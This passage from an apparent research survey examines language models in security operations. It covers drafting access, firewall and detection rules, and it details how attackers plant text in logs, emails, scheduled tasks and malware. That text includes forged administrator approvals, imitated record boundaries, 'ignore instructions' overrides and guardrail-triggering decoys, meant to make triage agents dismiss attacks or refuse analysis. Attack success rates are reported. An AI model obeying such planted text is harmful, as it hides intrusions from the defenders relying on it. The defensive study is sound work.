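The closest evidence comes from industrial paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on writing documents such as safety summaries and quality-control reports from source documents, with instructions hidden in the source documents or added to the end of the prompt. 57% of the attacks succeeded when the instructions were in the source document, as they would be in a manipulated design.

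Two kinds of attack in this study resemble attacks someone might make on a threat model. Instructions to leave information out succeeded in between 27% and 78% of trials, depending on the type of document. Instructions to replace true information with false succeeded in at least 74% of trials for every type. These figures include both ways of delivering the instructions. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept false information more readily because a request to correct a fact looks like ordinary work.

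Failure rates differed widely between models. Across all attacks, three small open models failed in more than 80% of trials, GPT-4o in 56% and a Claude Sonnet model in 11%. When the attack inserted false information, the Claude model accepted it in 45% of trials, but it left information out in only 5% of the trials that tested for omissions. The researchers did not check how accurate the documents were without an attack, so some of the omissions may have been ordinary mistakes. The tasks also mostly involved copying facts into a form, whereas threat modelling requires working out what the facts imply. The study shows that planted text can remove or change entries in a structured document, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in threat models.

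*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that false claims in code comments, even without any instructions, made four tools that search code for flaws miss more than 90% of the flaws tested. The claims were revised in response to the tools' answers if necessary.

A successful attack on a threat model could go unnoticed for a long time. When a triage tool wrongly dismisses an alert, the SIEM still holds a record that someone can reopen. But if a threat is missing from the threat model, the team has no reason to add a safeguard or write a detection rule, so an attack may not trigger an alert at all. In the web shop, the missing signature check might go unnoticed until an accountant finds that the shop has shipped more orders than customers paid for. The omission can also spread to new threat models, because tools such as ThreMoLIA use earlier ones as source material.

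An omission caused by an attacker looks the same as an ordinary one. STRIDE GPT now asks the model to support each threat with a quotation from the code, and a program checks that the quotation is in the file. This makes invented threats easier to catch, but omitted threats have no quotation to check. Reviewers can look for gaps by going through the diagram and asking why an element has no threats listed against it, especially where data crosses a trust boundary. If the reason is that a document describes the connection as safe, someone still has to test whether it is.

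## Recommending access rules, firewall rules and detection rules

Once a team knows how someone could attack a system, it writes rules to prevent or detect the attack. In the web shop, an access rule could stop outside contractors from reading the copied database, a firewall rule could limit which machines connect to it, and a detection rule could raise an alert when someone changes the price of an order. Language models can draft all of these, but a draft that looks right may still let an intruder in or stop legitimate work.

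### How a tool arrives at a rule

Some tools start from a stated intention, such as "let warehouse staff read orders but not change them". The model identifies who may do what to which data, and often writes this in a fixed format that an ordinary program converts into rules. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes a system that turns a request covering two destination address ranges and two network services into four rules. A network operator approves or corrects the model's output after each round.

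Other tools infer rules from a system's code and configuration. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads an application's code, comments and documentation. In one bookstore application, the documentation states that publishers can view their own books, but only the code shows that a book's owner is the publisher whose username is attached to it. A comment elsewhere adds an exception that lets one publisher see another's book. The tool has to combine all three sources into one policy.

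A tool can also learn rules from past activity. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) does this for Kubernetes, software that runs large applications as many small programs. It condenses logs of what each program did into a short summary, and a language model then writes permissions to match.

Access rules are usually meant to give each person or program only the permissions their work requires, a principle called least privilege. This limits what an intruder can do after taking over an account.

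Before a rule takes effect, a program called a validator can check whether it is well formed and return any errors to the model for correction. A person then reviews the rule. Some systems offer a report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. The team can then enforce the rule for a small group before extending it to everyone. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at Cerebras Systems, told SC Media (2026) that even a sound recommendation often needs preparation with the engineering team so that the fix doesn't cause more disruption than the original problem.

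### A permission used once a year

Suppose the web shop has a program that writes invoices every night. It uses a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. When the team set up the account, they let it read, change and delete everything in the shop's file stores. Over the past 90 days, the program has used only three permissions: reading orders, reading tax rates and writing invoices. It also needs a fourth, because every January it reads the previous year's invoices from an archive to prepare the annual accounts. It is now October, so the 90-day log doesn't include any use of that permission.

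A tool might propose any of these replacements:

| Proposed rule | Nightly invoices | January accounts | What an intruder with the account could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change everything in every store | Work | Work | Read or alter any file |
| Only the three permissions in the log | Work | Fail | Read orders and tax rates, write invoices |
| Those three, plus reading the archive | Work | Work | The same, and read old invoices |

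An automatic policy checker can compare each proposed rule with the existing one, as Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) explain in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*. The checker translates both rules into logical formulas and searches for requests that one rule allows and the other refuses. If it finds none, the rules are equivalent. If only one rule allows requests that the other refuses, that rule is strictly more permissive. If each rule allows requests that the other refuses, they are "incomparable".

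All three proposals allow less than the existing rule, so a checker that only looks for new access would pass them all. The team could add a ban on wildcards, symbols that stand for any name, which would catch the first proposal. The checker still could not detect that the second will fail in January. It could list the archive among the files the account can no longer read, but that list would also include everything the account never needed.

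The checker can catch the problem only if someone specifies that the account must be able to read the archive. The program's owner may know this, a year of logs would show it, and the code may show it too. *KubeCap* (2026) works out the system privileges a program needs from its source code, which can reveal privileges needed for tasks that did not run during a recording. But *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) warns that a cloud function may write logs without any explicit instruction in its code, so a tool that reads only the code could wrongly flag the permission to write logs as excessive.

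### Valid syntax, intended meaning and safe effect

A rule has valid syntax if the system that enforces it can read it. It has the intended meaning if it allows and blocks what its author wanted. It is safe in effect if it neither helps an attacker nor stops legitimate work on the live system. If the administrator asked for a rule that keeps only the permissions in use, the three-permission rule above has valid syntax and the intended meaning, but it is unsafe in effect because it breaks the January accounts.

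Models are much better at writing valid policy syntax than at writing policies that make the right decisions. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers asked GPT-4, now an old model, to write 100 cloud access policies from lists of requests to allow or deny. All 100 had valid syntax, but on average they handled only 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. They also asked GPT-4 to write policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. Most of the results were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each policy allowed some requests the other denied. When the researchers inspected the results manually, they found that vague descriptions had led to overly broad rules. More structured descriptions produced more precise policies in most cases.

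A model's clear explanation of a policy is weak evidence that it understands the policy's effects. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked models to predict which of 20 requests each Amazon cloud policy would allow. Half of the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score about 50%. The reasoning models scored 59.1% to 67.9%. They also had each model explain a policy and then rebuild it from the explanation alone. Reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 36.0% to 93.7% of the time, depending on the model.

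Mostofa and colleagues tested their policy-generating tool on whole applications, using 228 public code repositories. After automatic repairs, 99.0–100% of the tool's policies had valid syntax. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation, so the researchers could not use those as the correct answers. They had a different set of models write test requests with the expected decisions. The generated policies matched the expected decisions in 98.2–99.6% of cases when written in OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% in Cedar and 76.3–80.2% in Rego.

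Some of the tests were wrong. Manual review confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of a sample of 390, so faulty tests probably explain only part of the gap for Rego. High agreement between the policies and the tests can also mislead, because both come from the same code and documents and may repeat the same error if a comment is out of date.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two versions of a policy that looked different but had the same effect. Only 16 recognised that the new version removed no access. The researchers then gave them a tool in which a program computes exactly which files a policy allows access to and a language model shortens the result into a readable pattern. The tool measures how closely the pattern matches the exact result, which it shows instead if the match is too poor. With the tool, 38 of the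 41 answered correctly, though having already seen the policies once may have helped.

### Network rules and the limits of a log

Firewall rules depend on details that a plain-language request leaves out. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) lists object names, network zones, rule order and system defaults among them. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a correct rule that blocks contractors has no effect if an earlier rule lets everyone in. The paper also suggests screening proposed rules for dangerous patterns, such as a rule that lets any machine connect to any other.

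Sgan Cohen and colleagues tested KubeGuard on permissions and on network rules, which act as a firewall between an application's programs. They used two demonstration applications and scored the rules with F1.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | 1.00 | 0.607 |
| Tighten existing permissions | 0.953 | 0.808 |
| Write network rules | 0.935 | 0.793 |
| Tighten existing network rules | 0.961 | 0.504 |

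GPT-4o scored perfectly at writing permissions, but its score fell to 0.735 when the researchers added an explanation of the log data to the prompt. The correct answers came from the logs, so the scores measure how faithfully a model turned recorded activity into rules, not whether the logs included everything the applications needed. GPT-4o kept some permissions that did not appear in the logs. The researchers counted this as an error, though they called it acceptable because it preserved functionality. Under the same scoring, keeping the web shop's archive permission would count as an error.

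Sgan Cohen and colleagues ran each application for a week with programs that simulated users. The summaries of network and program activity changed little after about four hours, and the summaries used for permissions changed little after about 1.75 days. The researchers conclude that longer recording added little, though they acknowledge that the method needs representative traffic. Their conclusion holds for simulated users who repeat the same actions, but a short recording at a real company could miss monthly payrolls, annual accounts and emergency repairs.

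### Microsoft's Conditional Access trial

Conditional Access policies in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, set the conditions for signing in, such as requiring a second proof of identity. Microsoft unveiled an agent for managing these policies in March 2025. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Bringing Artificial Intelligence to Entra ID Conditional Access*, the agent observes how people connect and suggests how to fill gaps. It can also create policies in report-only mode for an administrator to approve.

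Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested the agent for Microsoft with 162 freelance administrators. They randomly assigned 79 to work with the agent and 83 without it, in a simulated small organisation. One task was to find which policies the organisation lacked from a "zero trust" baseline, a standard set based on checking every request, even from inside the company. Each task was worth up to one point.

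| Task | Score without agent | Score with agent | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two similar policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan a phased rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to policies | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

Microsoft bases its claim that accuracy improved by 48% on the higher total. The agent clearly helped, but administrators who used it still had an F1 score of only 0.46 at finding missing policies. The marking was also lenient in places. On the last task, administrators received full marks for choosing the right policy and at least half of the right users, so an answer with full marks could leave up to half of those users uncovered.

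The 43% time saving is partly an estimate. The average total time fell by 35%, from 61.9 minutes to 40.4. Bono and colleagues arrived at 43% by adding the extra time they calculated the control group would have needed to match the other group's accuracy. This is a fair way to compare groups that differ in accuracy, but a team that only wants to know how much sooner its administrators will finish should expect a saving closer to 35%.

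The administrators had read-only access, so none of their policies took effect. The trial tested whether they could choose the expected answer, but it did not measure how often the agent's policies would lock out staff or leave an account exposed. Unlike Microsoft's phishing trial, it included no planted errors, and Bono and colleagues say they did not measure over-reliance. If an administrator accepts a wrong suggestion, it could affect every sign-in the policy covers.

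### Detection rules that no one would deploy

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 27 open models descriptions of networks and their known weaknesses, and had them write rules for Snort, a network intrusion detection program. They then asked security experts whether they would use the rules. The best models produced valid syntax in up to 90% of cases, but usually only after a program had returned errors for them to correct. Only 21.74% of Llama 3.3 70B's rules were valid on the first attempt.

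Ten experts then reviewed rules by DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model that performed best overall. Each expert judged four rules, and 15 of the 40 judgements (37.5%) rated the rule correct and usable. The researchers had already removed rules with obviously made-up content, which probably made the result look better. But several of the experts had only about a year's experience with such systems, and newer models may write better rules.

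The experts most often complained that the rules were too general and would match ordinary traffic. Other rules contained factual mistakes. One monitored port 22, the usual network port for remote logins, although the relevant program used port 2222. Another was described as detecting password guessing on remote logins but examined file-sharing traffic. The experts rated the effort of repairing rejected rules at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and their trust in a system that deploys rules automatically at 2 out of 5.

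A model can also write rules that are too narrow. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares rules written by an AI tool from the email security company Sublime Security with rules written by the company's staff. The tool's rules covered a narrower range of malicious messages because it worked from a single email, while the staff drew on a large collection. The breadth of a model's rules may therefore depend on the evidence it receives as well as on its ability.

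Most other studies score detection rules without covering who would deploy them. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) reports 100% valid syntax for rules in Sigma, a common format that software converts into searches for different SIEMs, and separately assesses whether the rules detect the intended behaviour. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) tested models on 188 examples and found that valid syntax alone did not distinguish strong rules from merely well-formed ones. *CTI-REALM* (2026) bases only a quarter of its rule-quality score on syntax. *RulePilot* (2025) partly scores a rule by how closely its wording resembles an existing rule, which is risky because a single wildcard can change what a rule matches.

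A detection rule that works in a test may fail in a real SIEM. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) reports that one set of rules detected 30 of 50 attacks in artificial logs but only 15 of the same 50 in a working SIEM. An ordinary program wrote those rules, but rules written by a language model also depend on how each SIEM stores and searches its data. A team can test such rules by replaying recorded attacks and a few weeks of normal activity through its own SIEM.

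### When the log includes an intruder

A tool that learns from past activity treats everything an account did as necessary. If an intruder was using the account during the recording, the tool may count the intruder's actions as part of the account's normal work. This danger is inferred from how the tools work, since no published study appears to have tested it. Sgan Cohen and colleagues used simulated traffic with no intruder in it.

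Suppose someone stole the invoice program's password in August and has been copying customer addresses since. The 90-day log now shows four permissions in use, including reading customer records. A tool that keeps only the permissions in use would preserve the intruder's access and remove the program's access to the archive. The new rule would still be much narrower than the old one, so the team might reasonably believe the account was safer.

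In this case the intruder gains nothing new, because the account could already read those records, but the clean-up has approved access it should have removed. The effect could be worse where no rules existed before. If a network has no internal firewall, every connection succeeds, so a tool that writes the first rules from a log could explicitly permit the intruder's connections. A tool that treats refused requests as unmet needs might even recommend access the account never had.

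Rules inferred from code have a similar weakness. In the bookstore application, one comment was enough evidence for an exception, so an attacker who could edit comments might be able to create another exception. Comparing the logs with the code would make either attack harder. If the log shows the invoice program reading customer addresses but nothing in its code does so, someone should find out why before approving the permission. Teams can also exclude logs from periods when they know an intruder was present, but that doesn't help with an intruder they haven't found.

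### Exceptions that silence an alert

Suppose the web shop's backup program copies thousands of files every night and triggers a rule meant to catch data theft. After analysts have closed the alert 50 times, a tool might recommend an exception. If the exception covers every alert from the backup server, an intruder who takes over that server can copy files unnoticed. An exception limited to that program, account and destination, at the usual hour, leaves the intruder far fewer ways to copy files without triggering an alert.

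An attacker might also create the history that leads the tool to recommend an exception, for example by repeatedly triggering an alert with harmless activity until the tool classes it as noise. This too is an inference, since none of the studies above tested recommendations for exceptions. The attacker wouldn't need to give the model any instructions, although planted advice to take no action could have the same result. If the tool can apply its own changes, nobody would have a chance to object before the exception took effect.

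A team can test a proposed exception on old alerts before approving it. In Elastic's example of a rule with 48 false positives among 50 alerts, the team most needs to know whether the exception would also have hidden the other two. Staged attacks can test whether the exception would hide threats the team has not yet seen. An expiry date is also useful, because a bad exception shortens the queue as intended but hides the alerts that would have revealed the mistake.

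## How an attacker's text reaches the model

An attacker can get text to a company's triage tool without ever logging in to its systems. *Poisoning the Watchtower* assumes an attacker who can send traffic to the company's public services but has no account, no access to the internal network, and no way to change a record after the SIEM has stored it. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere, but not what instructions it has. They want the model to call the attack benign, leave it out of a summary, or recommend doing nothing.

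This attacker also cannot see the model's answer, so they cannot adjust their wording until it works. They can practise on publicly available models, though, and an attempt takes almost no extra effort because the request that probes the server can also carry the text meant for the model.

### One web request, step by step

In the web server example, each of the stranger's requests contains a page address and a user agent, a label that normally names the visitor's browser. The stranger chooses both, and the server cannot check whether the label is true. The stranger could add a sentence to the label claiming that the company has approved the scan.

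In the log line for the failed request, the server supplies the time and the error code, and the network connection supplies the sender's address. The stranger who sent the request wrote the page address and the user agent.

Blocking a request doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's text from the model, because a firewall also records what it blocks. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated such an attack, which it calls Ghostjacking. According to SecurityWeek, it targets AI agents that read records from Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, widely used services that protect or monitor websites and applications. The attacker plants the records in advance and waits for a user to ask the agent to review errors, according to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

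The SIEM then splits the log line into named fields. At this stage, an ordinary program can still tell which words came from the visitor, because the user agent has its own field. The SIEM may also shorten or alter a value, which could spoil the planted sentence. However, length limits can be weaker than documented. In LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a consultant at the security company tested how Windows records a failed login. The documented limit for the user name was 20 characters. He sent 120 characters as the user name and another 120 as the domain, and Windows recorded all 240.

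When a SIEM rule raises an alert, the triage agent searches for the sender's address, and its software adds the matching records to the prompt. In the simplest design, the software writes out each field's name and value. Anything an attacker wrote in those fields is then in the same run of text as the developer's instructions. Any label that marks it as data is also text, so the attacker can imitate it.

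A strict data format doesn't restore the boundary. Agents often receive search results in JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each value begins and ends. A program that reads JSON correctly treats a bracket inside a value as an ordinary character. A language model isn't bound by that rule, so text that imitates the end of a record can mislead it. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference, Nakajima demonstrated this on an agent that investigates compromised computers.

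Text planted in a log can't affect the model if the search that selects entries for it never retrieves that text. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a tool that gives a model only the log entries most relevant to an analyst's question. The researchers hid an instruction in one entry's user agent. The tool always retrieved the entry from a set of 50 but never from a set of 100. When they reworded the instruction to resemble a security event, the tool never retrieved the entry from 50 but always did from 100. An attacker would find it hard to predict which wording will be retrieved, but a defender can't rely on the search to exclude the planted text. A low success rate in a test may also mean only that the model never saw the text.

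A triage agent is probably easier to reach than that tool. The alert already identifies the attacker's activity, so a search for the same address will tend to return the attacker's other requests. Investigations also narrow the evidence to a few records, and the Emerging Evaluations Project found that planted text was most effective when batches were small.

### Other channels

An attacker can leave text for a model in many places besides web logs. These channels differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs.

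| Channel | Text the attacker can choose | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network and login records | Page addresses, user agents, domain names, attempted user names | A service that accepts their traffic |
| Emails | Subject, body, headers, attachments | An employee's address |
| Files and scripts | Comments, names, text the program never uses | A way to get the file examined |
| Artefacts from a compromised computer | Names and settings of scheduled tasks, commands | Control of that computer |
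| Outside lookups | Web pages and server replies | A server that the tool will contact |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | Descriptions of attacks, lists of suspicious addresses | A way to contribute to the feed |
| Notes on past cases | Claims that an earlier manipulated input introduced | One earlier success |

Logs from cloud services belong in the first row. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) presents test attacks covering five categories of these logs. An attacker has more room in an email than in a log field because they write the whole message. A phishing triage agent also reads messages that employees already find suspicious, so an unusually high share of its input is hostile.

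Artefacts are traces that investigators collect from a computer, such as its list of scheduled tasks. An attacker who can plant text in them has already broken in, but the injection may delay their discovery. Outside lookups can also bring in an attacker's text. If an agent investigates a suspicious connection by contacting the server at the other end, an attacker who controls that server can put text in its reply.

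Organisations share reports and known malicious addresses through threat-intelligence feeds. Someone who could add a false report might mislead every tool that uses the feed, whereas a planted log entry affects one company. A false listing could make a harmless address look dangerous even without a prompt injection.

A single successful manipulation could affect later alerts through stored case notes. Some agents, such as Elastic's, read analysts' reasons for closing earlier alerts. If an analyst accepts a manipulated summary and copies its explanation into the notes, a later agent may treat the attacker's claim as the analyst's judgement. A filter that checks only new log data would miss it. This is an inference from how such tools use past cases, not the result of a test.

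### Four kinds of injected text

*Poisoning the Watchtower* sorts injections into four classes by their wording. One class, the direct override, tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the verdict the attacker wants. It is the most studied class and the easiest to recognise.

In a "persona hijack", the attacker writes as a SOC administrator or team lead and states that the activity is approved. The text can look much like a note a real colleague might leave on an alert, which makes it harder for a model or a filter to reject.

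In "context manipulation", the attacker's text copies the trusted markers that separate log entries from the rest of the prompt, so that the log entries seem to end early and a finished verdict seems to follow. The attacker doesn't know the exact prompt, but many tools use similar formats, so a guess may be close enough.

The fourth class, "obfuscated payload", disguises an instruction as encoded or machine-generated data to get past filters that look for suspicious phrases. In the experiment, the researchers put a label for a common encoding in front of readable text instead of encoding it, so the results provide little evidence about instructions that a model would have to decode.

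Real injections often mix these classes. The one in Nakajima's main demonstration imitated the end of a record, claimed to come from a security administrator and ordered the agent to ignore what it had just read. Other injections don't fit the classes well. For example, an attacker might ask the model to falsify one detail, such as the source address, in an otherwise accurate summary. An analyst may find this harder to notice than a claim that nothing happened, because the rest of the summary matches the evidence.

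### Misleading a model without an instruction

An attacker can also mislead a tool through activity alone. As a decoy, they might make thousands of failed login attempts against a payroll server while quietly using a stolen password elsewhere. The payroll server alerts are accurate, and a triage agent would be right to escalate them, but they use up the analysts' attention. The Hugging Face intruder also used decoy activity.

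A flood of alerts can use up a tool's budget in the same way. At AIDA's rates of about $0.11 and 13 seconds per alert, an attacker who triggered 100,000 alerts would cost the team about $11,000, and a single copy of the system would need about 15 days to process them. The team can run many copies at once or cap its spending, but once it reaches the cap, someone has to decide what happens to the remaining alerts. If the tool closes them or leaves them at the back of the queue, the attacker gains time.

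A flood of events can also hide evidence within one investigation. If a search returns 50,000 routine-looking events from the attacker's program, they may not fit in the model's context window, and a summary of them may leave out the one successful login.

An attacker can make activity look routine, as well as leaving few traces for an agent's searches to find. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a malicious program for Apple computers that sets itself to start automatically under a name resembling that of an Apple service. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) describes a campaign that spreads malicious code through public libraries of software packages. It reports that samples from June 2026 could send traffic to a non-existent address on the website of the AI company Anthropic, apparently to blend in with ordinary use of AI. Anthropic's own systems were not involved.

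A month earlier, the attackers had found a way to run code inside the build system of TanStack, a legitimate software project. They published 84 malicious files across 42 of its packages within six minutes. TanStack's own build system produced the files, so they had valid digital proof of their origin. A model that assumed this proof meant the files were safe would have reached the wrong verdict, even with sound reasoning. A filter for suspicious instructions wouldn't have helped, because the misleading evidence contained none.

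An attacker may simply try to stop the model from giving a verdict. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, analysed a Shai-Hulud package for the security company JFrog. A file in the package opened with a passage that resembled classified documents about weapons, followed by the malicious code. The passage, which didn't claim that the file was safe, was apparently meant to trigger a guardrail, a separate safety filter that can cut off a model's answer.

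Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode he tried. Gemini's blocked it when a program called the model directly, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so a more capable model might not have solved the problem. These results apply to particular settings in June 2026, and suppliers often adjust their guardrails.

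A model's refusal to analyse a package is dangerous if the scanning software records it as "nothing found", because the package then passes although no model has judged it safe. Hugging Face's responders found that ordinary attack logs can also cause refusals, so an attacker may sometimes benefit from a refusal without planting anything.

SentinelLABS reports that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a simpler trigger, a fixed string intended to stop Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, from analysing the file. Frichette writes on the site Hacking the Cloud that anyone who can place the string in a prompt or in retrieved text can reliably stop Claude from responding. A fixed string is easier to search for before the file reaches the model than a passage about weapons, which can be worded in many ways.

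### What researchers have demonstrated

Demonstrations have covered several of these channels. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a consultant's tests on two unnamed models instructed to summarise logs for security analysts. He planted text in a web request and in the user name of a failed remote login, each time instructing the model to replace the sender's address with a false one and not to mention the change. Both models complied. The summary of the login also shortened the user name to "root", so an analyst who read only the summary would not have seen the planted instructions.

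In a later test, he used a failed Windows login to create a decoy. The summary named a payroll computer as the source, although the log recorded a different one. The model then recommended investigating the false address, which would have drawn analysts away from the real source. He reported the length of the fields to Microsoft, which decided the issue did not need an immediate fix.

These tests show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. For each planted text, LevelBlue published one answer in which the attack succeeded. The models received one log entry at a time, and their instructions did not warn them that logs might contain hostile text.

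In Nakajima's demonstration, an AI agent investigated a compromised Windows computer through Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines. When he placed text in the settings of a scheduled task, the agent reported that it had found no threat. With different text, the agent reported a legitimate browser update as malicious and made up reasons. He also hid text in a web server's reply, which the agent read when it looked into suspicious connections.

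Nakajima cites an earlier demonstration by the security company Sygnia, which put its text for the model in the comments of a command written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. A computer ignores comments when it runs a script, so an attacker can add them without affecting the malicious part. The command downloaded Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, and Sygnia reported that it could make AI summaries leave out such obvious signs of an attack.

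Most of these demonstrations don't address whether the text would survive passing through a real company's systems. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at DEF CON in 2026, Seymour catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that reach a working SIEM intact, then tests whether text in each one reaches the agents and changes what they do. The outcomes he considers include hidden attacks, decoys, agents that can't reach a conclusion, and agents that use their tools on the attacker's behalf.

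### What attackers have tried

Security companies have found injected text in real malware, but none of the cases below includes evidence that the text worked against a defender's tool. All of these cases involve files, while most of the demonstrations used logs. This may be partly because researchers share and study malicious files, whereas companies normally keep their logs private. A successful injection in a log would also look like any other wrongly dismissed alert, so the team might never discover it.

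An early example dates from June 2025, when an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program's author had named it Skynet and included a direct override, which told the model to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file contained no malware. Check Point Research tried the program on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the override. The program gathered private files but only printed their contents on the screen, so it was probably an experiment or one part of a larger project.

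The attempts from 2026 come from working malware. On 8 June, the security company Socket detected a wave of Shai-Hulud, called Hades, that had compromised 19 packages in Python's main public package library. Accounts of the injected text differ. Zscaler, relying on an analysis by StepSecurity, reports an instruction to classify the package as clean. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes a description of fake system instructions combined with content likely to cause a refusal. These accounts may describe different parts of the text or different versions of the file, of which Zscaler lists at least two. The technique was also used outside Python, since the package that Cohen analysed came from npm, a package library for JavaScript.

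It is also unclear who wrote the text. Zscaler links the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP, but the group published the campaign's complete source code on 12 May, so anyone could have adapted it after that.

The most elaborate attempt to mislead a model is in a program called macOS.Gaslight. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, formatted like the text an AI analysis tool might place around a file. Some are false reports that the session has expired or that the machine has run out of memory or disk space, and others are warnings of injection attacks. SentinelLABS believes the messages are meant to make a model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. It based its account on the program's code and doesn't report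 how any model responded to them.

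## How often manipulated inputs change verdicts and summaries

In tests published in 2026, planted text changed a language model's conclusion anywhere from never to every time. Much of the variation came from what the text claimed and what the analyst had asked the model to write.

### One model, three jobs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* gives the most detailed breakdown. The researchers generated artificial log entries from templates for common attacks, such as SQL injection and scanning. They added text from one of their four classes to an attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, then read the entries one at a time and labelled them, summarised them or recommended a response.

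They repeated this with four versions of the tool. The first had no defence. The second, field marking, put tags around each log field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read the entry. The fourth had field marking without the filter, and limited the answer to a few labels or prewritten sentences. Four classes of text, three jobs and four versions gave 48 combinations, and they tested each on 120 malicious and 80 benign entries. The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the attack succeeded.

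| Job | Planted text | No defence | Field marking | Marking and word filter | Marking and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
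| Advice | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The fourth class, instructions disguised as encoded data, never worked. Direct overrides, which tell the model to ignore its instructions, changed no labels. The researchers think this is because developers have trained models to resist that familiar wording. Text written as if it came from a SOC administrator or team lead changed 68% of labels when the tool had no defence.

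The study has no run without planted text, so it doesn't directly measure how often GPT-4o mini would have mislabelled these attacks anyway. But the model labelled none of the entries with direct overrides or disguised instructions as benign, so its ordinary error rate was probably close to zero, unless the planted text itself made it more suspicious. The false claims of authority therefore probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

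### Why summaries are easier to spoil

To mislabel an attack, the model has to call it benign despite the evidence in the entry, but a summary can mislead an analyst without saying anything false. In the web server example, a model might accurately write that a visitor requested several pages and received errors, but leave out that the visitor was searching for an unlocked administration page.

In the study, a summary counted as spoiled if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the log entry contradicted. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict spoiled 96% of summaries when the tool had no defence. None of those summaries was counted as explicitly labelling the entry benign, so a search for benign labels would have missed them.

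Part of the gap between summaries and labels comes from this broader definition, since a summary can fail in several ways and a label in only one. The count of explicit labels is also doubtful, because the paper's example of a spoiled summary includes the statement that the entry "has been classified as benign", while its table puts the rate of such labels at zero for this class under every defence. The paper doesn't explain how summaries were judged to have left out an attack, so the 96% is best treated as approximate. Even so, the gap between 96% and 17% is too large for a few scoring errors to explain.

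Manipulated inputs produced bad advice less often than they corrupted summaries, but bad advice can do more direct harm. In these cases, the model recommended no action on a real attack or discouraged the analyst from escalating it.

### What the simple defences changed

Averaged over all jobs and classes of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with field marking, 13.2% with the word filter and 11.8% with fixed output. These averages give equal weight to attacks that almost never work, which an attacker who has practised on a public model would avoid. If the attacker used the most successful class for each job, the average would be 68% with no defence, 43% with field marking, 26% with the word filter and 30% with fixed output. The difference between the word filter and fixed output in this case is within the margin of error.

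Fixed output helped against some attacks but not others. Compared with field marking alone, it cut the success rate of imitated-structure attacks from 75% to 38% for summaries and from 37% to 10% for advice, but it raised the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 15% to 33%. This can happen because fixed output restricts only the format of the answer. The model still reads the false claim and can still give the wrong label "benign", which the format allows.

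The researchers suggest that when the model has few options, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to label more entries benign. A model that can write freely might instead warn the analyst that the entry contains both a claim of approval and a SQL injection. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

No version of the tool combined the word filter with fixed output, so it is unclear whether the two would work better together. The study also doesn't report how the defences affected the 80 benign entries. A defence that made the model flag every entry as suspicious would therefore have excellent results in the table, even though it would give analysts more work.

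### Higher rates with more models

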